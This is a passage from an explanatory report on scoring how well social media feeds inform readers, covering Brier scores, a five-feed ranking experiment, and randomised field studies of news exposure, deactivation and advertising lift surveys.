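Cara and Dan both moved by 20 percentage points, and both could honestly have given a delta, so only the score distinguishes them. Dan loses more than Cara gains because squaring makes large errors count for more.

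### Why honest answers score best

The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) looked for a scoring rule that would not tempt forecasters to publish whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. His version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here.

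If someone believes a claim with probability p but reports r, the score they should expect is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever they report, and (r − p)² is zero only when they report what they believe. The table shows the scores Cara should expect after reading, when she thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true. The last column uses the unsquared difference between report and outcome. Lower scores are better in both columns.

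| Cara reports | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the reader is scored by the plain difference, she does best by claiming to be certain even though she isn't. The Brier score removes this incentive, because she does best by reporting what she actually believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if an honest report is the only one with the best expected score. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus grade their users with such rules (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025).

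This protection applies to each answer separately, and a service could easily lose it by paying readers for improvement. Before reading, Cara believes the claim at 40% and expects a score of 0.24 if she reports that belief. If she reports 0% instead, she expects a worse score of 0.40, which will make her later answer look like a bigger improvement. The service should therefore pay for accuracy on both occasions and calculate the improvement separately.

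People don't always respond to these rules as the mathematics predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a widely used method that should reward honest answers, and found that telling people about the incentives made them less truthful. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. In a test of learning, this would hide some of the change. If a reader's belief in a true claim rises from 40% to 80% and she reports it honestly, her score improves by 0.32. If she instead reports values halfway between her beliefs and 50%, she appears to move from 45% to 65%, and the measured improvement is only 0.18.

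Just asking readers what they believe may often be good enough. In an online study, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several payment methods with an unpaid question. According to 190researchblog, in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the methods that were better in theory did not always produce better data. Paying for accuracy also gives people a reason to study, as the bonus in the web search experiment may have done.

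### Why one question is not enough

Cara's improvement could have been luck. Suppose the posts contained good evidence, and the chance of a rate cut given that evidence really was 60%. Moving from 40% to 60% was then exactly right. But there was a 40% chance that the bank would leave rates alone, in which case her score would have worsened by 0.20 and Dan's would have improved.

On average, a reader who makes the same change as Cara in such cases improves by 0.04 per question, since 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.04. The result for any single question is five times that size and often has the wrong sign. The reader would have to answer about 100 unrelated questions before the average improvement was twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance. Asking a million readers about the same rate cut wouldn't solve this, because the bank's one decision would move all their scores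 in the same direction.

Scores on settled facts, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, don't depend on how future events turn out, but a badly chosen set of questions can still make them misleading. If every claim in a test is true, a feed that makes people more gullible will appear to educate them. When a reader's confidence in every claim rises from 40% to 60%, their score improves by 0.20 on each true claim and worsens by 0.20 on each false one, so a test with equal numbers of both would show no gain.

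Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, avoided this problem by measuring how well Americans could tell true claims from false ones. In two large panel studies, on the 2020 election and on COVID-19, use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in that ability. These findings are correlational and concern overall time on the platforms, so they don't show the effect of a particular way of ranking posts.

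Scores on different questions are also hard to compare. A reader whose feed is about astronomy will do well at predicting the dates of eclipses, and one whose feed is about shares will do badly at predicting next month's prices, even if the second has learned more. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. Comparing each reader with their own earlier answers helps, but people who already know a lot have less room to improve, as in the search studies.

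### An experiment with five feeds

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen scored people's beliefs before and after they read differently ranked feeds. They published a further version in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

The researchers first needed posts and information about who liked them. They wrote 72 short posts by paraphrasing real ones from X, Facebook, Reddit and the debating site Kialo. There were six topics, with six posts for and six against the claim in each. Three of the claims were predictions that nobody could yet check:

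- The S&P 500 share index would close lower on 31 July 2023 than on 31 January (false).
- July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (true).
- President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% on 31 July (false).

The other three were matters of opinion: whether social media platforms should never remove content, whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and whether religion has been good for humanity.

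In the first wave, 497 Americans upvoted, downvoted or passed on each post. They upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with their existing view and 24% of those that disagreed with it. They were also more likely to vote, up or down, on posts that a Google tool rated as more toxic. Words expressing certainty made no detectable difference.

For the second wave, the researchers recruited a new sample, half liberal and half conservative, of whom 995 remained after exclusions. Each person gave a belief from 0 to 100 on a topic, read a feed of three posts, voted on them and gave their belief again. They did this for all six topics. Chance decided which of five rules picked their posts:

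| Rule | Posts shown on each topic |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three of the 12 |
| Engagement | The three with the most votes, counting upvotes and downvotes together |
| Personalised engagement | The three with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | The three whose upvotes were most evenly balanced between the two sides |
| "Intelligence-based" | The three with the highest total of upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own side |

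The last rule is meant to show people "inconvenient facts" that their own side overlooks and the other side values. Burton had proposed this type of ranking in 2023 in *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

The researchers used three outcomes. T is 100 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't, B is a person's belief, and B̄ is the average belief in a group:

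- change in consensus = variance of B after − variance of B before
- change in group error = (T − B̄ after)² − (T − B̄ before)²
- change in individual error = average of (B after − T)² − average of (B before − T)²

A negative number means more agreement on the first measure and more accuracy on the other two, group error and individual error. Group error is calculated by treating the average belief as one person's forecast. Individual error is the average of each person's Brier score, on a scale of 0 to 10,000.

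To compare two rules, the researchers drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often a group from one condition improved more than a group from the other, where 50% would mean no difference. These are the results for intelligence-based ranking on the three predictions, averaged over the topics, with effect sizes in standard deviations in brackets.

| Intelligence-based ranking against | Better group accuracy | Better individual accuracy |
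|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% (0.61) | 80% (1.20) |
| Personalised engagement | 60% (0.35) | 72% (0.82) |
| Bridging | 57% (0.26) | 59% (0.32) |
| Engagement, not personalised | 17% (−1.35) | 25% (−0.97) |

Intelligence-based ranking beat three of its rivals but lost clearly to plain engagement ranking, which simply showed everyone the posts with the most votes.

Bridging was supposed to bring people together on the three matters of opinion. It did this better than personalised engagement in 65% of comparisons, but better than random posts in only 35%, intelligence-based ranking in 33% and plain engagement in 38%. Burton and colleagues describe both hypotheses as partially supported, but the rule they had set in advance required a method to beat only one of its four rivals in more than 51% of comparisons.

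### The feed that people found most insightful

After the last topic, people rated how civil, emotional and insightful their posts had been. Those who had seen the personalised engagement feeds gave their posts higher ratings for insight than people in any other condition gave theirs, by 0.30 to 0.71 standard deviations. They also gave more upvotes and fewer downvotes, but ended up with less accurate beliefs and less agreement than people in any other condition.

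People rated the plain engagement feeds as the least civil and the most emotional, and as less insightful than the bridging and intelligence-based feeds. Yet the engagement feeds left people more accurate than the intelligence-based ones did. A service that chose its ranking rule by asking "Were these posts insightful?" would have chosen the rule that left people least accurate.

Press coverage has simplified the result. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, Burton says that the intelligence algorithm improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", but this is true only of personalised engagement. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* links posts with high engagement to less accurate beliefs and also omits the plain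 engagement result, though it does say the effects depended heavily on the topic. In this experiment accuracy suffered with engagement from the reader's own side, but someone who read only these accounts would conclude that rewarding any engagement harms accuracy.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a post that annoys conservatives and delights liberals collects votes from both, so plain engagement ranking can show it to everybody, including people it contradicts. Personalised engagement ranking shows people what their own side applauds. But the difference could also reflect the small number of posts and predictions tested. Plain engagement ranking showed everyone the same three posts on each topic, so its success on the three predictions rests on nine posts. If most of those nine happened to argue for what later came true, the rule would have done well even if it has no general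 merit. Two of the three predictions were also false, so a feed that made people slightly more doubtful about everything would have gained on two of the three topics.

The effect sizes also look larger than they are. Each condition had about 199 people, so any two random groups of 100 from the same condition share about half their members, and group averages vary only about 7% as much as individuals do. An advantage of 1.20 standard deviations between such groups corresponds to roughly 0.08 between individuals on a single topic. A gap that small between two sets of 199 people could easily arise by chance. This conversion is rough, since the gap on one of the three topics may be larger than the average, but it is a reason not to treat the order of the five rules as settled. Burton and colleagues avoided standard significance tests because they could have made the p-values as small as they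 liked by drawing more groups.

A feed of three posts, followed immediately by a question about them, also has little in common with months of scrolling. The supply of posts was fixed too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that tests of individual beliefs don't capture how ranking affects what people post.

Even so, the experiment shows that researchers can score changes in belief fairly cheaply and without a platform's help. They would learn much more about the rules by repeating it with 100 predictions instead of three.

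### Accurate people and accurate groups

The three outcomes in the experiment are connected. For any group:

average individual error = group error + variance of beliefs

People can therefore become more accurate on average because the group's overall view has improved, or merely because their beliefs have moved closer together. The table shows four invented people who give their beliefs about a true claim and then read one of two feeds. Errors are on the 0 to 1 scale.

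| | Beliefs | Average belief | Group error | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 60% | 0.160 | 0.210 |
| After the first feed | 58%, 58%, 58%, 58% | 58% | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| After the second feed | 10%, 40%, 100%, 100% | 62.5% | 0.141 | 0.293 |

The first feed makes individuals more accurate and the group less accurate, and the second does the reverse. Which result is better depends on what people will do with their beliefs. If each person is deciding whether to ask a doctor for antibiotics, individual accuracy matters, because each acts on their own belief and not on the group's average. If they will pool their forecasts, the group's accuracy matters more, and some disagreement is harmless or even useful. Burton and colleagues give the example of predicting whether the sea will rise by more than 30 centimetres by 2100, where getting everyone to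 agree doesn't help if they agree on the wrong answer.

An average can also hide a group of people who are getting worse. In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people trying to work out whether A or B is true, when the answer is A. Each simulated person starts with one piece of evidence of known reliability. This evidence is right about 59% of the time on average, so a sizeable minority initially lean towards B by chance. They then meet in pairs, honestly share their best evidence and update their beliefs with Bayes' rule.

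Two settings matter. One is homophily, the tendency to meet people with similar beliefs. The chance that two people meet is proportional to:

(1 − difference between their beliefs)ʰ

When h is 0, everyone is equally likely to meet. When h is 10, someone who gives A a 30% chance is about 1,000 times more likely to meet another person at 30% than one at 80%. The other setting is how many pieces of evidence people can share at each meeting. They divide these between A and B in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who is 80% sure of B and can share ten pieces shares eight for B and two for A.

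When people share plenty of evidence, nearly everyone arrives at A if homophily is weak, but the population splits if it is strong. People who started out favoring A, the right answer, become surer of it, while those who started out favoring B exchange evidence for it and convince each other. When people can share only a little, the results are moderate regardless of homophily. More sharing therefore helps a mixed population but can harm a divided one, especially the people who began with the wrong answer. Even in the worst conditions, the population still gained something on average.

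Stein and colleagues argue that if free sharing can go wrong among ideal reasoners, it could well go wrong among real people. But their reasoners are not quite ideal, because they take each piece of evidence at face value and ignore the fact that somebody selected it. A person who knew that her friends all leaned towards B would discount what they chose to tell her. The effect was also weaker when the initial evidence was better. The simulation therefore shows a possible mechanism, but it can't be used to estimate how common that mechanism is.

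It does show why a service should break down its results by what readers believed at the start. Suppose 70 readers move from 60% to 95% confidence in a true claim, and 30 move from 40% to 20%, as Dan did. The average Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.19. Judged by that average, the feed would look educational, although 30 of the 100 readers are further from the truth than before.

### Truth as the aim of inquiry

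Scoring readers with a Brier score assumes that the point of reading is to form accurate beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defends a similar view in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). He judges social practices, from journalism to court procedure, by whether they lead people to believe more truths and fewer falsehoods about questions that interest them. He values a belief by the person's confidence in the true answer, so Cara's move from 40% to 60% is worth 0.2. The earlier table used the same subtraction, which would give Cara a reason to exaggerate if she were paid by the result. That flaw matters less for Goldman, because he wanted to evaluate practices, not reward people for what they report.

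Other philosophers think the goal of inquiry is understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argues that understanding involves grasping how pieces of information fit together and explain one another, which someone can fail to do while knowing each piece. Catherine Elgin goes further in *True Enough* (2017), arguing that real understanding can include models that scientists know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but she holds that it can be part of understanding how gases behave. On her view, a test that penalised every literally false belief could mark people down for learning some good science.

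Someone on Goldman's side could answer that a physicist believes that treating molecules as points gives nearly the right results, which is true, and not that they are points. This seems right for physicists, and it suggests wording test questions to be about what the model predicts. It seems less convincing for a beginner who has only the simplified picture and takes it literally, but still understands more than before.

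The disagreement may matter less for measurement than it first appears, because better questions can test for some kinds of understanding. Suppose one reader memorises "antibiotics don't help colds" from an article, and another learns from a different article that antibiotics act on bacteria while viruses cause colds. Asking both readers whether antibiotics help with flu or strep throat, which neither article mentions, could reveal the difference in their understanding.

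| Claim | Truth | Memoriser | Score | Reader who understands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics help a cold | False | 5% | 0.0025 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Antibiotics help flu | False | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Antibiotics help strep throat | True | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |

Only the last two questions can distinguish the two readers, as long as the second reader also knows that a virus causes flu and bacteria cause strep throat. Kvanvig's example is a person who can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, so he too expects understanding to show in a range of answers. But he doesn't equate understanding with the answers, since a person could in principle memorise them all.

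Asking a wide range of questions also reveals learning that is too narrow. In an experiment by Giwon Bahg and colleagues, reported in SciTechDaily's *How Your Online Feed Gives You the Illusion of Knowing More*, 346 people studied categories of imaginary aliens. When a personalisation algorithm chose what they studied, they explored only part of the material, then often gave wrong answers with great confidence. A test limited to what the algorithm had shown them could have missed these errors.

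### Reasons, importance and time

Two readers can reach the same true belief for different reasons. One becomes 95% sure that a vaccine is safe after reading about a large trial, and the other because a favourite singer recommended it. They get the same score. Goldman can say that trusting singers will produce many false beliefs in the long run, so a long enough test would reveal the difference. That works only if the test includes some of the singer's false opinions.

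Plato raised a version of this problem in the *Meno*. A man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as a man who knows the way, but Socrates says that true opinions tend to run away unless reasons tie them down. His claim is partly a prediction, which a service could test by asking readers again later. For example, the second reader will probably change his mind if the singer changes hers.

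Beliefs also fade because people forget. Suppose Ana drops from 80% to 10% on the false claim that antibiotics shorten colds, but a month later is back at 60%. Her Brier score goes from 0.64 to 0.01 and then to 0.36, so her improvement is 0.63 immediately after reading but only 0.28 a month later. Burton and colleagues' experiment would have recorded the first figure. A later test is better evidence of lasting benefit, but it costs more, loses people who don't come back, and also reflects whatever else they have read in the meantime. The first test can also affect the results of the second by prompting people to look up the answer.

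Some questions matter much more than others, but a plain average counts them equally. A service could weight each question, and the weighted total would still reward honest answers if the service fixed the weights beforehand. Choosing the weights is the hard part. Goldman leaves it largely to what interests the person. This respects readers, but a football fan who cares only about transfer news would get a perfect score for knowing it. An editor might give more weight to health and elections, but readers could reasonably question her authority to decide what matters.

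Even on a single question, a larger gain in accuracy can be less useful than a smaller one. Suppose Ana is choosing between two washing machines again, and the first is more reliable. If her belief in it rises from 45% to 55%, she buys the better machine instead of the worse one, and her score improves by 0.10. If her belief then rises from 55% to 95%, her score improves by another 0.20, but she still buys the same machine. Brier mentioned a similar complaint among meteorologists, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful ones.

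### Questions with no agreed answer

A belief such as "religion has been a good thing for humanity" can't be given a Brier score, because there is no accepted outcome to compare it with. Burton and colleagues measured consensus on such topics instead, but consensus is not a weaker form of accuracy, because the variance in a group's opinions falls just as much if everyone adopts a crude view as if everyone adopts a thoughtful one. A reader who finishes a good essay on religion less sure of her opinion may have gained a lot from it, and may also have increased the group's variance.

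A service can often still score the factual questions around a disputed one. It could ask what proportion of people hold each view, or which of several arguments the other side makes. A reader can be right or wrong about what other people think and approve of. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* covers four experiments on this with 7,295 people in a simulated feed, and Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on the live platform Bluesky in which engagement ranking made users worse at perceiving social norms. A reader could answer all these questions correctly without learning whether religion has been good for humanity, but she would at least know what the people who disagree with her believe.

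## Testing whether a feed caused the change

Even when a question has an agreed answer, a better score after reading doesn't show that the reading caused the improvement, since Ana might have learned the answer from her pharmacist. To find out, researchers need a randomised comparison group, often a very large one.

### What a comparison group removes

Suppose 1,000 people take a quiz on current affairs, use a new feed for two months and then take a second quiz. Their average score rises from 50% to 58%. But there was an election in those two months, so almost everyone heard more news than usual, and the first quiz may have prompted some people to look things up. Another 1,000 people kept their old feed, and their average rose from 50% to 56%. The effect of the new feed is the difference between the two improvements:

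effect = (58 − 50) − (56 − 50) = 2 percentage points

Economists call this a difference in differences. Without the second group, the feed's effect would have looked four times as large as it was. Leaving out the second group can also hide a benefit. If the second quiz is harder and the averages fall to 45% with the new feed and 43% with the old one, the new feed still helped by two points, although its readers seem to have got worse.

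Researchers should assign feeds at random. If people could choose, those already following the election would probably pick the feed with more news, and their scores would have risen more anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

If people drop out, the groups may no longer be comparable. Suppose each group contains 500 people who follow politics and score 60%, and 500 who don't and score 40%. The new feed teaches nobody anything, but half of those in its group who don't follow politics find it dull and leave before the final quiz. The average among those who remain is 53%, compared with 50% in the other group, so the feed wrongly appears to have taught people something.

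### How many people a test needs

If a feed has a small effect, a small experiment will probably miss it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the experiments in which the feed has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d.

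| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.07 | 3,200 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.003 | 1.7 million |

These figures apply when researchers test people only once, at the end. Adding a test at the start can reduce the number of people needed, but only if first scores predict final scores well. When researchers subtract each person's first score from their last, the number needed is multiplied by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two scores. For an effect of 0.03, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the number to about 3,500 per group. A correlation of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a correlation of zero doubles it to 34,900, because subtracting an unrelated score only adds noise.

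This rules out measuring how much most single posts add to a reader's general knowledge. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 9,386 people saw 196 million items in their feeds over six months, or about 21,000 each. If just 1,000 of the posts a reader saw produced an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, in equal shares, each would have an effect of 0.00003 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take 17.4 billion people per group, about twice the world's population.

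A question about the post's own subject is much more sensitive. Suppose one in 50 readers of the antibiotics article is like Ana and lowers her belief in the false claim by 70 percentage points, while the rest are like Ben and don't change. Belief then falls by 1.4 points on average. If readers' beliefs have a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect is 0.047 standard deviations, and the service needs about 7,200 answers from people who saw the article and 7,200 from people who didn't. If one person in 100 answers, it has to ask about 1.4 million people. A widely read article could have enough readers for this test, but a post with 5,000 readers wouldn't, even if all of them answered.

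Researchers have therefore mostly tested changes to a whole feed. Burton and colleagues used invented feeds that people read in one sitting, but other experiments have changed the feeds people use every day.

### Two weeks of following the news

Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. A random half got accounts run by widely trusted, non-partisan news organisations, and the rest got accounts about cooking, cinema or art. In surveys before and after the two weeks, everyone took a quiz and judged whether news stories were true. The second survey added questions about events that had happened in between, so nobody could have known the answers at the start.

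The news group improved more on the quiz, by 0.12 correct answers per person (0.07 standard deviations), or about one extra right answer for every eight people. They also got better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, because they became more willing to believe the true stories. Their belief in the false stories did not change detectably, which suggests that the extra news did not simply make them more credulous.

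They did not feel better informed (estimated effect 0.01 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.05). A service that relied on asking people how informed they felt would have found no difference between the news accounts and the cooking accounts.

The quiz gain was larger, at 0.12 standard deviations, among people who followed both accounts, turned on notifications and kept following. This fits the idea that people learned from the news itself, but it is weaker evidence than the main result. Because participants chose whether to comply with their random assignment, those who kept following two news accounts for a fortnight may differ from those who kept following two cooking accounts.

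### Six months of five new rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues' experiment was larger and longer. Participants installed a browser extension on their computers that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the top posts to the researchers' server, which reordered them or replaced some and sent the result back. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged after the same delay, so that the effect of a slower page wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the ranking.

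People were randomly assigned to the control group or to one of five rankings. Two of the rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved hostile posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties. The fifth, called Add News, inserted posts from 95 reputable news outlets, which made up no more than 15% of what a person saw each day.

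Across all five, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own side and the other side narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and the ranking that challenged stereotypes.

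Stray and colleagues tested news knowledge by showing people five recent headlines, some of them altered to be false, and asking which events had happened. They found no significant effect from the rankings combined or from any single one. They call this surprising for Add News, which they had designed to increase knowledge.

The average may hide a difference between Democrats and other participants. The new rankings lowered news knowledge by 0.147 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats, a statistically significant fall. Among Democrats, the estimate was a rise of about 0.05, which could easily be chance. This is one of 24 comparisons in the table, covering eight outcomes and three characteristics, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

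### Why the results differ

The larger experiment was worse at detecting changes in knowledge, which is part of the answer. The ranges and detection limits below are calculated from the published estimates and their margins of error, all in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% range | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| News quiz, Altay and colleagues | +0.07 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.08 |
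| News quiz, all five rankings | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 | 0.13 |
| News quiz, Add News | −0.09 | −0.22 to 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Hostility between parties, all five rankings | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.03 |

The same people, or a subset of them, took part in the last three comparisons, yet the margin of error for all five rankings was almost four times as large for knowledge as for hostility. This is probably because people's first scores predicted their later ones less well for knowledge. Feelings about the other party change little in a few months, but scores on a five-question quiz with new headlines each time can vary a lot, and subtracting one score from another adds noise. Even if Add News had taught people as much as Altay and colleagues' news accounts did, the experiment would probably have missed it.

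The estimate for Add News was negative, so low precision doesn't explain everything. The gap between that estimate and the gain in France and Germany is a little over twice the gap's margin of error, so it could be due to chance but probably isn't due only to chance.

The dose was also very different. Participants in Add News and its control group spent an average of about 8.4 minutes a day actively using the three sites on their computers. If inserted posts made up the full 15% and got a proportional share of attention, Add News supplied at most about 76 seconds of extra news a day. More than half of all participants said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day, but the extension couldn't reach most of that time if they were on their phones. Add News started on Facebook only on 21 October, eight days before the first follow-up survey opened, and the software that collected Facebook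 posts for it failed at about the time of that survey.

Altay and colleagues' participants could get headlines on their phones all day, even when they weren't using the app. Following an account can also lead people to read more elsewhere. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) ran a five-week experiment on Facebook in which people could easily follow or unfollow news pages. They estimate that following a news page more than doubled the chance that a person visited it in the next month. A browser extension that inserts a post into a feed doesn't create that lasting connection with a source.

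The choice of questions also affects whether a test detects learning. Stray and colleagues took their headlines from the top political stories on Google News, such as whether Mike Johnson had been re-elected speaker of the House of Representatives. In an election season, people in the control group could hardly avoid such stories. Add News also chose posts similar to what each person had already been viewing, so a football fan might have learned plenty from it that questions about Congress would miss.

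Scoring can hide learning too. In *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues), participants rated political claims on a four-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and political events on an equivalent scale. They earned a mark only for choosing the extreme answer on the correct side. Someone who moved from "definitely false" to "probably true" on a true claim would have learned a lot but scored zero both times. One claim marked true was that violent crimes are at historic lows across the US, and a careful reader might well answer "probably true" to that. This scoring rewards confidence as well as knowledge, and the Brier score would have separated the two.

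For that experiment, Jaidka and colleagues solved the problem of reaching phones by building an app that showed people their own X feed for 28 days, with changes such as hiding posts by political leaders. They report that blocking political leaders made people less susceptible to misinformation. But only about half of the 1,214 people they assigned to a group stayed to the end. If the three groups were of equal size, that left roughly 200 in each, enough to detect an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations without using scores from a test at the start. A significant estimate from an experiment of that size is often too large, because a smaller one wouldn't have been significant.

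Stray and colleagues lost even more people. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and answered at least one survey, and 3,739 answered the last one. The share who answered a follow-up survey was nearly the same in every group, so dropouts probably didn't bias the result the way they did in the dull feed example. But they made it less precise, and the people who remained may be more patient with surveys and browser extensions than most people are.

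None of this shows that Add News would have taught people more at a higher dose. The evidence suggests that two weeks of chosen, trusted news accounts produced a small gain in knowledge, but nobody yet knows whether inserting news into a feed does the same.

### Turning a feed off

Earlier experiments mostly removed something from people's feeds. In 2020, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order for three months around the US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes, polarisation or political knowledge.

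In another part of the same project, *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Polarisation and opinions again stayed the same. But participants saw less political news and did worse on questions about it, although the researchers weren't sure the same would hold for all users. Reshares have a reputation for spreading falsehoods, but here they also seem to have kept people informed.

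*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the conclusion many people drew from the results on attitudes, that ranking has little political influence. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Unlike the Meta study, this one included enough people who had been using the chronological feed to test the effect of turning the ranking on.

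Turning the ranked feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Turning it off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists and they kept following them afterwards, so the ranking still influenced what they saw in their chronological feeds. An experiment that only turns a ranking off could therefore find no effect even if the ranking had changed people's views years earlier.

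The estimated effect of turning the ranking on is based on 1,206 people, so its size is uncertain. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions, such as whether the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were acceptable and what people thought of President Zelensky of Ukraine, but didn't test what people knew. The ranking persuaded some people, but the experiment doesn't show whether it left them better or worse informed. The ranking also demoted posts by traditional news media, which could affect what people know if they learn from those posts.

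The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* explains the Meta results differently, arguing that those studies tested the wrong changes. The newer rankings select posts that might reduce hostility, which a chronological feed doesn't do. Both explanations could be right, since the earlier one concerns what the old feed had already done and this one concerns what the new feed contained.

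The most drastic test is to remove the service. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users became slightly happier and less polarised, but their news knowledge fell by about 0.19 standard deviations. They had been getting some of their news from Facebook and didn't fully replace it from other sources.

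Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom left the platform for six weeks. This time, leaving Facebook had no significant effect on a combined measure of knowledge. Further analysis suggested that people who left knew less about general news but may have believed less of the misinformation online. If so, the two changes partly cancelled out in the combined measure, which showed neither.

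Measuring polarisation is a poor substitute for testing knowledge, because a service could make its users friendlier towards their opponents without making them better informed about those opponents. Polarisation fell in the 2018 experiment even though people learned less. It also fell with the five new rankings, while users' knowledge showed no clear change.

### Surveys that platforms already sell

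Large platforms already run randomised tests of beliefs for advertisers. In a lift survey, the platform withholds an advert from a random share of the people due to see it. It then asks some people in both groups a question, such as whether they have heard of a brand or think a vaccine is safe. The lift is the difference between the two groups' answers. If 54% of those who saw the advert say yes and 52% of the others do, the lift is two percentage points.

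To measure an advert's effect, the platform has to compare people who saw it with people who would have seen it but weren't shown it. Heavy users are more likely to come across any given advert, and they may also already know more about the product. Comparing viewers with everyone else would count any such difference as an effect of the advert. An ordinary feed could avoid this by recording when it would have shown a post and randomizing whether the post appears.

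Lift surveys can measure very small effects when researchers pool many campaigns that ask similar questions. *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) combined 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram adverts about COVID-19 vaccines. The campaigns came from 174 public health organisations, cost about $40 million and reached 2.1 billion people. On average, they shifted people's stated beliefs by close to 1%, at a cost of about $3.41 for each person influenced. They were especially effective at increasing factual knowledge of how to get a vaccine.

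Researchers could rarely have measured an effect of that size from a single campaign. If half of people already answer yes, detecting a rise of one percentage point takes about 39,000 answers in each group. Pooling hundreds of experiments gives a precise average but much less information about whether any one advert worked.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media*, used the same kind of survey to test a skill. They ran short video adverts on YouTube explaining manipulation techniques, such as presenting two options as if there were no others. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers, and some people who hadn't seen the videos, to identify the technique in an example. Of the 22,632 people who answered, those who had seen a video were about 5% better at this on average.

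The researchers asked a question with a right answer, unlike a question about attitudes to a brand. But they asked it soon after the video, and it tested whether people could spot a technique rather than tell true claims from false ones. A report about a famine can use emotional or calm language whether or not it is true.

### What stops their use for ordinary posts

Lift measures persuasion, so a service that wanted to measure whether posts inform readers would also need the right answer to each question. For an ad, the advertiser supplies the question and pays for the survey. Nobody does either for the millions of ordinary posts that appear each day, and many of those posts make no claim that a question could test.

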